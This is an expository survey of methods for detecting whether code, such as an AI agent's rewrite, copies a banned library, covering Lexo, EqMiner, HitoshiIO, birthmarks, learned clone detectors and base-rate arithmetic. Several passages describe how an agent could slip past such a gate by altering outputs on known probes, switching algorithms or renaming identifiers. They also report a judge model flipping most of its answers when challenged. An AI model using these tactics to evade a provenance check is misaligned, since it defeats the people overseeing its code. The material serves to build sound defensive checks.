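That evidence is easy to get for the table-driven CRC-32 routine. Apart from the table lookups, the routine only shifts, masks and XORs bits, and these operations preserve the affine form. The lookups preserve it too, because every table entry is the XOR of the entries for the separate bits of its index. For example, entry 3 (0x26D930AC) is the XOR of entry 1 (0x1DB71064) and entry 2 (0x3B6E20C8). Each additional message length needs its own n + 1 tests, where n is the length in bits. Few libraries have such a simple structure, and date parsers and web clients don't.

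### Lexo and the event-stream attack

*Lexo* (Lamprou, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows how well a limited set of inputs and outputs can stand in for a real library. The system is designed to replace packages that may contain hidden malicious code. A language model reads the package's source and writes test inputs. Lexo runs the package on them in isolation and records what it returns, or the type and message of any error. A separate model instance, which never sees the source, then writes a replacement from these input-output pairs. Lexo checks the replacement against the pairs, allows up to three revisions and finally runs the original developers' tests. It rejects packages that return functions or use the clock, files or network, because its pairs can't represent these behaviours.

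The researchers tried Lexo on 147 harmless packages, most of them small, from the JavaScript, Python and Ruby registries. With GPT-5 mini, it used an average of 32 pairs per package, which ran 93% of the code.

| Model | Matched all pairs and passed developer tests | Matched all pairs but failed developer tests | Failed some pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 86 | 18 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 43 | 45 |
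| GPT-3.5 | 35 | 14 | 98 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 15 | 129 |

GPT-5 mini succeeded on 86 packages, and it did equally well when the researchers withheld the libraries' names. But 18 of the 104 replacements that matched every pair, about one in six, failed the developers' tests, which isn't surprising with so few inputs. Passing even 32 independent random tests would show only that two programs differ on less than about 9% of the input distribution.

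Lexo's best-known test case is the 2018 attack on event-stream, a popular JavaScript library. Attackers added a dependency, flatmap-stream, that stole account details from the Copay Bitcoin wallet. The malicious code ran only inside Copay, on certain platforms, and with a connection to the live Bitcoin network. The package returned correct results even while this code was running.

The researchers ran Lexo on a re-creation of flatmap-stream. Over three rounds, it collected 13 pairs, which covered 74% of the code and never triggered the hidden part. Lexo's replacement matched all 13 pairs, passed all five event-stream tests and contained no malicious code. The process took a little over ten minutes and cost $0.10.

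Lexo benefited from missing the hidden code, because the replacement then left it out. A gate that compared the two packages on the same 13 pairs would find no difference between them, even though only one steals. Triggering the theft wouldn't help unless the gate also recorded network traffic, since the return values stay the same. The only warning in the test results was that a quarter of the code hadn't run. Low coverage is weak evidence of an attack, though, because coverage of one harmless package in the trial was only 4%.

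### Defending a similarity threshold

Compiler engineers look for differences in behavior because they may reveal bugs. If a provenance check rejects only exact equivalence, the agent's code passes when it shows any difference from the original, even one caused by a small bug in a near-copy. To catch near-copies, the check has to reject code above some level of agreement with the original, such as 95%.

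It is straightforward to measure how often Q and L agree, but much harder to justify the threshold. If they agree on 9,700 of 10,000 independent inputs, the true rate is 97%, give or take about 0.3 percentage points.

Simple functions can score highly by chance. Only 52 of the 256 possible byte values are plain English letters, so a function that always answers "not a letter" agrees with `isalpha` on 80% of random bytes. Yang and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in ProgramBench by discarding any test that a dummy program could pass.

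The score also depends on the mix of inputs. If the beta suffix decides the answer in 10% of the test comparisons, the semver replacement that ignores beta suffixes scores 90% and passes a gate that rejects scores above 95%. If the suffix decides only 2%, the same code scores 98% and the gate rejects it. The gate's owner therefore has to set the mix before the test and justify it.

Inputs recorded from the project are a sensible choice because they make evasion hard. To get below a 95% threshold, an agent would have to return different results on more than 5% of the calls the project makes, and many such changes would break the project. But any independent implementation that works for the project would also tend to score highly on these inputs.

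Correct programs can behave differently when a task leaves room for choice. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that comparison with a reference can reject valid alternatives, which may return other permissible outputs or handle unspecified inputs differently. Both an independent program and a rewrite whose author made different choices may therefore score well below 100% in such a comparison.

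To justify a threshold, the gate's owner would need to test it on known rewrites and on independent implementations of the same task, and report how many of each it rejects. For a tightly specified function such as CRC-32, correct programs in both groups score 100%, so no threshold can separate them. The gate could enforce a ban on all correct implementations of that function, but not a ban on rewrites alone.

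## Identifying a library by its input-output behaviour

Differential testing compares one suspect function with one library function. A repository with 500 functions and a catalogue of 20,000 functions from banned libraries would need ten million such comparisons. A behavioural fingerprint, which is a stored record of a function's responses to chosen inputs, avoids most of that work. The checker fixes a list of probe inputs, runs every catalogued function on them once and stores a hash of the results. It then runs each suspect function on the same probes and looks up the hash:

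```python
def fingerprint(f):
    results = [normalise(run(f, x)) for x in PROBES]
    return sha256(encode(results))

catalogue = {}
for L in banned_functions:
    catalogue.setdefault(fingerprint(L), []).append(L.name)

matches = catalogue.get(fingerprint(Q), [])
```

This takes 20,500 sets of runs, and the checker can reuse the 20,000 for the catalogue with every new repository.

The hash makes the lookup fast, but one different result changes the whole fingerprint. The `normalise` step can round decimals and put unordered results in a standard order, although two nearly equal numbers can still round in different directions. Hashing the probes in groups allows partial matches. With 20 probes in five groups of four, a function that differs on one probe still matches on four groups.

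How much a match reveals depends on how varied the outputs are. Ten probes of a function that answers yes or no can produce only 2^10, or 1,024, different fingerprints, so among 20,000 such functions, many must share a fingerprint. For CRC-32, a single probe can be enough, because an unrelated function that spreads its outputs evenly over 32-bit numbers has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of matching CRC-32's output of 0xCBF43926 for the text `123456789`. The checker also has to keep its probes secret, since an agent that knew them could avoid a match by changing its code's output for one probe and no other input.

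### EqMiner

*Automatic mining of functionally equivalent code fragments via random testing* (Jiang and Su, 2009) grouped code by its outputs to find duplicated functionality in the Linux kernel. Its tool, EqMiner, cuts each C function into fragments of consecutive statements. It treats variables that a fragment reads before setting as inputs, and values that the fragment sets but doesn't use afterwards as outputs. It then runs all the fragments on the same random numbers and separates any two whose outputs differ. Because two fragments may take the same inputs in a different order, EqMiner tries up to 120 orders for each test.

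*Scalable Detection of Similar Code* (Jiang, 2009) describes running EqMiner on the kernel code that it could process, which yielded about 6.5 million fragments of at least ten statements. The team sampled up to 100 fragments from each function, leaving 830,319, and ran each on ten random inputs. After 189 hours on a computer cluster, and with overlapping fragments removed, EqMiner had found 32,996 groups of fragments with matching behaviour.

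Ten tests are few, so Jiang reran 1,913 fragments from 128 of the groups on 100 new inputs. On these inputs, 28% of the fragments gave a different result from the fragment that represented their group, and another 100 inputs raised the figure to 32%. Most of the fragments that differed still matched some other fragment, so only 3% to 3.5% were false matches by a looser measure. A gate checks whether code matches one particular library function, so it needs the stricter measure.

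Some correct matches were also useless. The largest group had 3,842 fragments, which commonly did various work and then copied an input to the output.

In a smaller trial on sorting routines, EqMiner grouped bubble sort, selection sort and non-recursive versions of merge sort and quicksort together, although they use different algorithms. It missed the recursive versions because it replaces every function call with a random value, including a routine's calls to itself. It also missed heap sort until Jiang added a statement that used a leftover variable, which EqMiner had wrongly treated as an output. A checker that compares only whole functions with declared inputs and results would avoid some of these errors, but it would miss a library function that an agent had written into the middle of a longer one.

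### HitoshiIO

Random numbers work poorly as inputs to object-oriented programs, whose functions often expect objects with many linked parts. *Challenges of the Dynamic Detection of Functionally Similar Code Fragments* (2018) tried to repeat the approach on Java and ran into several such limits. In *Identifying Functionally Similar Code in Complex Codebases*, Su, Bell and colleagues report that this attempt could run only 28% of the target methods (Java's term for functions) in five projects.

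HitoshiIO runs the whole program on its usual data instead of generating inputs, and records each method's inputs and outputs, including changes to shared objects. To compare the outputs of two calls, it divides the number of values they share by the number of distinct values across the two sets. For example, {3, 7, 9} and {3, 7, 12} share two of four distinct values, so they score 0.5. HitoshiIO scores inputs the same way, then combines the two scores so that a pair of calls rates highly only if both scores are high.

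The similarity of two methods is the score of their best-matching pair of calls. This rule is lenient, because a function that doubles a number and one that squares it would match perfectly if each received a 2 even once.

Su and colleagues ran HitoshiIO on 118 entries to the programming contest Google Code Jam, which contained 825 methods averaging 8.6 lines. It reported 874 matching pairs, and the comparison took under 15 minutes. Two master's students examined 114 of the pairs for about three minutes each. They judged 78 (68%) to be functionally similar and 17 (15%) to be false matches, and could not decide on the other 19. Nobody knew how many similar pairs the entries contained, so the test can't show how many HitoshiIO missed.

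HitoshiIO's precision seems to depend heavily on the test. SLACC, a later tool that matches Java code with Python code, reached a precision of 86.7% in a comparison where HitoshiIO reached only 30.7%. Better test collections may make such results easier to compare. *Dataset of Functionally Equivalent Java Methods* (Higo, 2024) provides one for evaluating clone detectors.

HitoshiIO's method is hard to turn into a catalogue. A project with its own date parser will seldom pass it the same dates that someone recorded when cataloguing a banned date library. The gate could replay the project's inputs through the library, but it would then be testing pairs again.

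### Dynamic birthmarks

*Challenges in Behavioral Code Clone Detection* (Su, Bell and Kaiser) points out that comparing inputs and outputs ignores what a program does in between. A software birthmark is a set of characteristics extracted from a program to recognise copies of it. Static birthmarks come from the code itself, and dynamic ones come from running it. *Malware Detection Using Dynamic Birthmarks* (Vemparala, Di Troia and colleagues, 2019) describes dynamic birthmarks such as the order and frequency of calls to outside functions. Another records how a Java program uses its operand stack, where the Java virtual machine keeps intermediate values.

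Many ways of disguising a program don't change the record of the calls it makes when it runs. Renaming variables doesn't affect the calls, and extra code that never runs adds nothing to the record. But this record, a kind of software birthmark, covers only the code that runs during the test.

A new algorithm changes a program's trace much more than its outputs. For the nine bytes of `123456789`, the bit-by-bit CRC-32 routine tests and shifts 72 times, while the table version makes 18 table lookups. The two routines have identical output fingerprints, but their instruction traces would look quite different. Neither calls an outside function to calculate the checksum, so a birthmark based on such calls would have almost nothing to compare.

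Call records work better when the job requires outside calls. Any replacement for axios has to open a network connection, whatever its internal design. But an independent web client has to open one too, because the task requires it.

A matching detailed execution trace is better evidence of copying than matching outputs. Two programmers who write sorting routines will produce the same sorted lists, but they may compare items in a different order. Su, Bell and colleagues (2016) accordingly use separate names in *Code Relatives* for code with similar execution traces and code with similar inputs and outputs. But a gate that relies on traces can miss a rewrite, because an agent can remove the evidence by choosing another algorithm, and it may do so without intending to hide anything.

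### Partial reuse and chance matches

A project may take only a few files from a library, and averaging similarity over all its files would hide the match. If 2 of 200 files match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2, the average is 0.208. Averaging only the 1% of files that match best gives a score of 1. But tiny generic files often match by chance, and they can fill that top 1% even in unrelated projects.

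*Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity* (Fedorov, Monden and colleagues, June 2026) tests a way to handle both problems. It uses a static birthmark, the set of short instruction sequences in each compiled Java file. The method finds each file's best match in the other project, gives small files less weight and averages only the highest scores. A file's weight is the logarithm of its number of distinct sequences, divided by the largest such logarithm in either project. If the largest file has 2,000 distinct sequences, a perfect match between two files with 20 each scores ln 20 / ln 2,000, or 0.39.

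The team tested this on 35 open-source projects, with four versions of each. Two versions of the same project counted as reuse, and two different projects with the same purpose counted as independent. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of reuse pairs detected and the share of independent pairs correctly identified as independent, so a method had to do well on both to score well.

| Method | Average score |
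|---|---|
| Best 1% of matches, with size weights | 0.950 |
| All best matches, no weights | 0.897 |
| Earlier method that compares in one direction | 0.815 |
| Random guessing | 0.471 |

Without the weights, the median score for the best 1% fell below that of random guessing, even though the team had already removed every file with 30 or fewer logical lines.

These scores are upper limits, because the researchers chose each category's similarity threshold using the same pairs they scored. Successive versions of a project also tend to share a lot of text, which makes them much easier to match than a rewrite. This design would count a release such as chardet 7.0.0 as reuse, but the dataset was not built to test such cases, and the study included no deliberately disguised code.

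Behavioural fingerprints have the same two problems. A project may reproduce only three of a library's 300 functions, and simple functions match by chance, as EqMiner's largest group shows. The checker could give less weight to fingerprints that many unrelated functions share. Fedorov and colleagues tested only static birthmarks, so their results don't show how well this would work.

### Learning a model by sending inputs

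A list of separate calls is a poor way to identify a program whose responses depend on what happened before, such as a network server. Researchers often model such a program as a Mealy machine, which has a finite number of states. Each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state.

*Family-Based Fingerprint Analysis* (Damasceno and Strüber, 2022) describes active model learning, in which an algorithm sends chosen sequences of inputs to a program and constructs a machine that would give the same responses. The algorithm then tries further sequences and revises the machine whenever its responses differ from the program's. The finished machine serves as the fingerprint. In the paper's example, two versions of a game character respond to the inputs `start` and `end`. The older version returns 1 and then 0, while the newer returns 1 both times, so this one sequence tells them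 apart.

Without a limit on the program's number of states, no amount of such testing can prove that the learned machine is correct, because the program could match it for a million inputs and then behave differently. With a limit, a finite test is enough, because if two machines with n and m states differ, some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs exposes the difference. For example, if there are two possible inputs, the learned machine has two states and the program has at most three, then four inputs are enough to expose any difference. Trying all 16 sequences of that length, with a restart before each, therefore settles whether the two are equivalent.

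Trying every input sequence soon becomes impractical, but the W-method, a test procedure from the 1970s, needs far fewer. For a learned machine with n states, no two equivalent, and k possible inputs, the method needs at most (nk + 1)(n − 1) sequences if the program has no more than n states. For 20 states and ten inputs, that is 3,819. Allowing the program one extra state raises the maximum to 42,009, and allowing five extra raises it to about 424 million.

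A limit on states can therefore rule out a difference that random tests would almost certainly miss. A machine that reads a 64-bit number one bit at a time and reacts to a single secret value needs at least 64 states to keep track of its progress, so a program with at most 20 states can't contain such a trigger.

The limit on the number of states has to come from something other than the tests, such as a review of the code. This may be feasible for a small protocol component, but a program with just one 64-bit variable can have 2^64 states. Searching a catalogue can also be slow. Damasceno and Strüber report that, in the worst case, the time needed to match an unknown program against a group of learned fingerprints grows exponentially with the size of the group.

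Gorke and Armknecht (2019), in *Reverse Fingerprinting*, use stored inputs and outputs for a related task, checking which version of a program a cloud provider is running. Version labels are easy to fake. They made a server running PHP 7.1.1 report version 20.9.85, and the scanner WhatRuns displayed the false number. Instead of relying on the label, their scheme sends inputs that the versions respond to differently, with random values mixed in so that the provider can't prepare the answers.

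They concede that the scheme fails if the provider completely converts one program into another, since no input would then reveal the difference. They consider this unlikely because installing the right version would be easier. An agent under a library ban doesn't have that option, and the MirrorCode results suggest that conversion has become practical.

### Same function or same origin

A match can support a claim about what code does or a claim about where it came from. Matching outputs are direct evidence that two programs compute the same function, at least on the probes. They are evidence of copying only to the extent that copied code is more likely than independent code to produce them:

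odds of copying after the match = odds before × P(match if copied) / P(match if independent)

For CRC-32, both probabilities are 1 if the programs are correct, so a match leaves the odds unchanged. The HitoshiIO trial suggests that independent matches are common outside formal standards too. The tool skipped pairs of methods that one person had written in the same year, so most of the 874 matches were probably between different contestants. About half paired methods from different contest problems. Some contestants may have shared code, but many short functions have only one sensible result.

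A shared quirk or bug can be stronger evidence of copying than shared correct behaviour, because the task doesn't require it, but its strength depends on how often independent code has the same quirk. Suppose a banned JavaScript library reads 31 February 2023 as 3 March. If nine in ten copies kept this behaviour and one in ten independent parsers had it, finding it would multiply the odds of copying by nine. But the figure for independent parsers might be far above one in ten, because any parser that relies on JavaScript's built-in `Date` object could have the same quirk. `Date` makes the same conversion when it receives the year, month and day as numbers.

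An agent can also pick up quirks without seeing any source code. The agents in MirrorCode, for example, had to reproduce any odd results that appeared in the tests. A shared quirk may therefore come from observing the library's behaviour rather than copying its source code.

### Vulnerabilities that come back

Security flaws are a useful test case because a rewriter has a good reason to leave them out. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, October 2026) reports on SafeLibs, a project in which agents reimplemented 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, including the image library libpng and the encryption library libgcrypt. Rust prevents many memory errors, so the project told the agents about the original libraries' other known vulnerabilities and instructed them to avoid these.

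The researchers then had an agent search each new library for the old flaws. A single search found several per library on average. People make similar mistakes when they rewrite software, and the researchers cite the Rust version of the standard Unix tools and Huawei's reimplementation of Android as examples.

This is good evidence that rewriting a library doesn't reliably remove its flaws, but much weaker evidence that a shared flaw reveals copying, because the researchers didn't run the same search on independent libraries for the same tasks. Some flaws may be mistakes that almost anyone would make, such as forgetting to limit the size of an image before decoding it. The agents failed to avoid flaws they had been warned about, which fits that explanation but would also fit a close translation of the original code. The paper doesn't specify whether the agents could read the original source.

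The count is also uncertain. The searching agent knew which flaws to look for, and agents in the same paper often reported flaws that weren't real. On about 25 web applications, they reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a demonstration. A second round of automated review halved the list, but Bajaj and colleagues still found many false alarms when they checked the rest by hand.

If an organisation banned a library because of its vulnerabilities, the gate can test the replacement for them without determining where the new code came from. It can run the replacement on the inputs that trigger each known flaw in the library and reject the code if a flaw reappears. These tests should run in isolation because some inputs may crash the replacement. Passing shows only that those inputs don't trigger the flaws, since a rewrite may contain the same flaw but require a different input to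 trigger it.

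## Semantic clone detection

Testing a suspected rewrite requires code that runs, suitable inputs and a decision about which functions to compare, whereas a learned clone detector needs only the source text. It takes two pieces of code, usually single functions, and outputs a score or a yes-or-no answer on whether they are semantic (Type-4) clones, which do the same job with different syntax. Its developers train it on pairs labelled as clones or non-clones, hoping it will also classify new pairs correctly.

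### From code to a score

Most learned detectors use a neural network to convert each function into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) explains how the network's input varies between detectors. CodeBERT processes the code as a sequence of tokens. ASTNN splits the syntax tree, which records how statements and expressions nest, into smaller trees. GraphCodeBERT combines tokens with data flow, a record of where each variable gets its value. CodeGrid keeps the layout of the code on the page and processes it like an image.

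The detector then has to compare two embeddings, z₁ and z₂. One common method is cosine similarity, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

sim(z₁, z₂) = (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

For the toy embeddings (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2), the top of the fraction is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 and each length is 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. This is not an 89% chance that the functions are clones. The detector calls the pair a clone if the similarity reaches a threshold. Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026) found in *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* that the best threshold for a detector from September 2026 was 0.75 for Java and 0.90 for C. With those thresholds, a pair scoring 0.89 would be called a clone in Java but not in C.

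Other detectors pass the embeddings to a trained classifier, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. As an estimate of the probability that a pair is a clone, this number depends on how common clones were in the training data. If half of the training pairs were clones but almost none of the pairs a gate checks are, the estimate will be much too high.

It is also possible to skip the embeddings, put both functions in a prompt and ask a language model whether they are clones.

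Researchers usually report recall, precision and F1. Recall is the share of true clones that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

### What BigCloneBench labels

Much of the research relies on BigCloneBench, a collection of Java functions. Its developers chose 43 functionalities, such as copying a file, and searched 25,000 open-source projects for functions likely to contain them. People then checked the candidates. Any two functions confirmed for the same functionality count as clones, which gives more than 8 million clone pairs.

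Learned detectors do well on this data. Heinze (2026), in *Zero-shot Evaluation of Deep Learning for Java Code Clone Detection*, retrained five of them on a standard subset and got F1 scores between 0.93 and 0.95. Three conventional matchers found only about 1% of the clones.

However, many of BigCloneBench's labels are wrong. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul manually checked pairs from the category with the least shared syntax, which is supposed to hold the semantic clones, and judged 93.9% of them mislabelled. The errors arise because the benchmark counts two functions as clones if they share one task, whatever else they do. For example, it pairs a function that copies a file to a local folder with one that connects to a server, copies a file there and closes the connection. A gate that uses a detector trained on such pairs to ban a file-copying library might flag any long function that copies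 a file along the way.

The benchmark's imbalance is another problem. Its developers designed it to measure recall, so it has about 8.6 million clone pairs and only 279,000 non-clone pairs. A program that labeled every pair a clone would have a precision of 97%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.98. Copied files account for more than half of the clone pairs. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and concluded that these problems may affect the results of 128. They don't object to using it for its original purpose, testing whether tools find clones with similar text.

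Identifier names also reveal many of the answers in BigCloneBench. A deliberately crude model that uses only the identifiers in each function can do about as well on this benchmark as recent deep-learning detectors. An agent that chooses its own names would remove that clue.

### Functions absent from the training data

Even with correct labels, a random split makes the test too easy. If different pairs of Fibonacci functions appear in the training and test sets, a detector can succeed by learning what Fibonacci code looks like. Such a detector is little help to a gate's owner who wants to ban a library whose functions were not in the training data.

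Kitsios and colleagues tested this with three detectors, using a version of BigCloneBench rebalanced to 100 clone and 100 non-clone pairs for each of 23 functionalities. In one experiment, they trained the detectors on 22 functionalities and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for all 23. They also trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, which pairs answers to the same Stack Overflow question, and vice versa.

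The remedy they tried was contrastive learning, which trains the embeddings themselves rather than a classifier that answers yes or no. For a clone pair, the penalty is the squared distance between the two embeddings, so training pulls them together. A non-clone pair incurs a penalty only if its embeddings are closer than a set margin, so training pushes them apart until they reach it. In the table, each pair of figures gives the F1 score before and after this change.

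| Detector | Functionality seen in training | One functionality held out | BigCloneBench to SemanticCloneBench | SemanticCloneBench to BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0% | 85.5% → 85.7% | 65.7% → 84.1% | 63.2% → 67.6% |
| ASTNN | 93.8% | 77.3% → 73.6% | 65.2% → 70.7% | 42.7% → 68.3% |
| CodeGrid | 97.8% | 66.7% → 75.6% | 63.8% → 64.4% | 49.8% → 67.2% |

Before the change, F1 fell by 31 points on average. The abstract gives the largest drop as 48 points, although ASTNN's worst result is 51 points below its original score. Contrastive learning recovered 9 points on average and at most 26.

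The remaining scores are worse than they look, because labeling every pair a clone gives an F1 score of 66.7% on a test set with equal numbers of clones and non-clones. None of the three original detectors reached that when the researchers switched datasets, and their accuracy was close to chance, between 49% and 52%. Contrastive learning raised CodeBERT's accuracy on SemanticCloneBench from 49.8% to 84.8%, but CodeGrid's only from 51.0% to 51.3%.

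Heinze's tests on four other Java datasets had similar results, with F1 falling by about 41 points on average. The most realistic of the four, SeSaMe, comes from large open-source projects and has 66 clone pairs and 546 non-clone pairs. CodeBERT found 94% of the clones, but its precision was 15%, so it must have flagged roughly 410 of the 612 pairs to find 62 clones. NIL, a conventional matcher, found 53% of the clones with no false positives. But it found only 14% on SemanticCloneBench and 19% among programming-contest solutions, where the clones share less text. An agent's rewrite from scratch would probably be closer to those cases.

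### A detector trained only on clones

Contrastive learning needs examples of non-clones, and the choice of examples affects what the detector learns. If the code fragments in a non-clone pair are too different, the detector can rely on trivial clues. LWVIC4Code, by Marchezan and colleagues, starts from CodeBERT and trains only on clone pairs, so it needs no non-clone examples.

A network trained only on clone pairs could minimise its error by giving every function the same embedding. To prevent this, LWVIC4Code's training objective combines three terms. The first pulls the embeddings of a clone pair together, the second keeps each number in the embedding varying from function to function, and the third discourages different numbers from carrying the same information. The objective applies at every layer, with more weight on the deeper ones.

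The main test used GPTCloneBench, a collection of functions that GPT-3 rewrote from human-written originals. These rewrites are closer to a library rewrite than two strangers' answers to the same contest problem would be. The table compares the tested method's F1 scores with those of the contrastive version of CodeBERT and of DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small language model that received only a prompt.

| Language | LWVIC4Code | Contrastive CodeBERT | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
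|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 0.977 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| Java | 0.968 | 0.804 | 0.879 |
| Python | 0.920 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| C | 0.866 | 0.570 | 0.715 |

LWVIC4Code also checked about 44,000 pairs in under ten minutes, while the language models needed dozens of hours. Its scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best threshold for each language and the training pairs came from the same collection as the test pairs. When they trained on a separate Python dataset, the best F1 score was 0.925 for C# but only slightly above 0.7 for C. DeepSeek-R1 missed more clones on GPTCloneBench, but at least 99% of the pairs it flagged were clones in every language, compared with 88% to 97% for LWVIC4Code. That difference could matter more than F1 for a gate that rejects code.

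### Asking a language model

Language models depend less on a particular training set. In the study by Kitsios and colleagues, the F1 scores of three models fell by only 3 points on average when the example in the prompt had different functionality from the pair being tested. The models scored between 59% and 68% on BigCloneBench, but between 95% and 99% on a collection of C contest solutions with a stricter definition of a clone.

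*An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) found the same contrast with five models and seven datasets. Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues drew the datasets from CodeNet and BigCloneBench and matched them for textual similarity, so that neither source had more look-alike pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 score of 0.943 on Java contest solutions from CodeNet. Its score on BigCloneBench was 0.52 lower on average across four prompts.

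The researchers conclude that high accuracy on contest programs doesn't carry over to open-source software. Among the clone pairs with the least shared text, o3-mini recognised up to 90% in CodeNet and less than 1% in BigCloneBench. But wrong labels could explain much of the drop. If only about 6% of the low-similarity pairs labelled as clones in BigCloneBench are real clones, even a perfect detector would recognise only about 6% of them.

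CodeNet has the opposite weakness. Its non-clones solve different problems, such as sorting and printing a calendar, so they are easy to tell apart, and most of the models had a precision close to 100% with at least one prompt. A gate has to handle harder cases, such as a function that resembles the library's but does something slightly different. Contest labels are also unreliable for clones, since many supposedly equivalent pairs in EquiBench turned out to behave differently.

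Scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.832 when asked whether two programs solve identical problems with the same inputs and outputs, but 0.345 when asked to list the similar lines first. Mistral, a small open model, scored 0.474 with the first of these prompts and 0.934 with another. Most models repeated at least 90% of their answers over five identical requests, but Llama 3.1 changed at least 40% of its answers.

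Newer models have nearly solved the basic task. The benchmark *CodeWalk* (October 2026) reports an accuracy of 98.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 95.3% for Kimi-K3 on single pairs. A harder version chains pairs into longer programs, which are equivalent only if every stage is. With ten pairs, accuracy fell to 72.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 73.3% for Kimi-K3. Both models still recognised nearly all the programs that differed, but their accuracy on equivalent ones fell from above 97% to about 50%.

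Some decline is inevitable, because a judge that is right about each pair 97% of the time would be right about all ten only 74% of the time. The models did considerably worse than that, increasingly answering "not equivalent" when the code was equivalent. A gate that submitted whole modules to such a model would therefore miss many faithful rewrites. Comparing one function at a time should work better if the agent has kept the library's division into functions.

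### HyClone

A detector can also combine a language model's classification with execution. *HyClone* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) first prompts a model to classify whether two Python functions are clones. If the model classifies them as non-clones, it then generates test inputs for each function, and HyClone runs both functions on both sets. HyClone reclassifies the pair as clones if the outputs match on at least 80% of each set.

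The evaluation used 751 labelled pairs, with 16 test inputs per function. The figures below compare the model alone with the full system. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-clones that the system flags.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% → 81% | 53% → 51% | 0.11 → 0.64 | 1% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58% → 85% | 54% → 50% | 0.56 → 0.63 | 10% → 19% |
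| Qwen3-235B | 68% → 85% | 53% → 49% | 0.59 → 0.62 | 13% → 20% |

Execution found many clones that the models had missed, especially with GPT-4o-mini, which had rejected nearly every pair. But about half of the pairs HyClone flagged were still not clones. Its design makes these errors hard to avoid, because it only runs pairs the model has rejected and so can't correct a pair the model wrongly called a clone. The 80% rule also lets through functions that disagree on up to a fifth of the inputs, and HyClone discards inputs that cause errors, so it can't detect differences in how the functions handle them.

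With GPT-4o-mini, increasing the number of test inputs from one to 50 reduced false alarms from 190 to 102 but also lowered recall from 90% to 74%.

A gate would do better to test the pairs the model flags, because tests are better suited to removing false alarms than to confirming clones. Execution can also help a learned detector. FuzzTuning, a method that *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes, adds examples of a program's inputs and outputs to the code the detector receives. This raised CodeBERT's score from 84.3 to 92.0 out of 100 on a search for programs that solve the same problem, with separate problems for training and testing.

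Liang and colleagues also tested whether the models changed their answers when asked to reconsider, sometimes with a statement that challenged the first answer. When the challenge came in the same conversation, DeepSeek-V3 changed 75.6% of its answers and its accuracy fell from 84% to 16%. In a new conversation, it changed only 4.3%. The other two models changed fewer than 5% in either case. Newer models may be steadier, but a gate can still take the easy precaution of giving the model only the code, without comments or any message from the agent that wrote it.

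### One rewrite in a thousand functions

The benchmarks contain far more clones than a gate would encounter. Suppose 1 in 1,000 submitted functions is a rewrite of a banned library's code, and a detector catches 95% of rewrites and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Out of 100,000 functions:

- 100 are rewrites, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are not, and the detector flags 1,998 of them.

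That makes 2,093 alarms, of which 95 are correct, or about 4.5%. In general, if p is the share of rewrites, s the share of rewrites that the detector catches and f the false-alarm rate,

P(rewrite | alarm) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The result depends heavily on p, which a gate's owner seldom knows:

| Share of functions that are rewrites | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2, as in a balanced benchmark | 97.9% |
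| 1 in 10 | 84.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 32.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. At HyClone's false-alarm rate of 17% with GPT-4o-mini, about 1 alarm in 200 would be correct.

A 2% false-alarm rate is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because benchmarks measure the rate per pair of functions, while a gate has to compare every submitted function with every function in the library. If the library has 300 functions and each comparison has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, 99.8% of innocent functions would trigger at least one. To keep the rate at 2% per submitted function, the rate per pair would have to be about 0.007%. Real errors are not independent, so the figures would differ, but no study described here measures false-alarm rates that low.

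Automatic rejection would be unworkable even at a false-alarm rate of 2% per function. A repository of 500 functions with no rewrites would produce ten false alarms on average, and the chance of it producing none would be about 1 in 24,000.

### Choosing what to test or review

The same detector could still save a reviewer much work. In the example, it narrows 100,000 functions to 2,093 while keeping 95 of the 100 rewrites. It also indicates which library function each flagged function resembles, so a tester can run the two against each other instead of searching millions of possible matches.

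Suppose the gate then runs a differential test that confirms 90% of the flagged rewrites and clears 99% of the other flagged functions. About 86 rewrites and 20 other functions would remain, so 81% of the remaining alarms would be correct. The 99% figure is too high if many false alarms are independent implementations of the same function, because the test would confirm those too.

Blockchain code gives some idea of how such a search performs outside a benchmark. In *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions*, Sannini, Salzano and colleagues (2026) searched about 300,000 smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, for functions with similar comments but dissimilar code. They manually checked 1,155 pairs and found a precision of 59% and a recall of 97%. An earlier tool, EClone, had a precision of 29.6% in a separate study. A person can review a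 list with 59% precision, but a gate that rejected every match would be wrong about two times in five, which is too often. The method also needs comments, which three quarters of the functions lacked. When a language model wrote the comments, precision was 75%.

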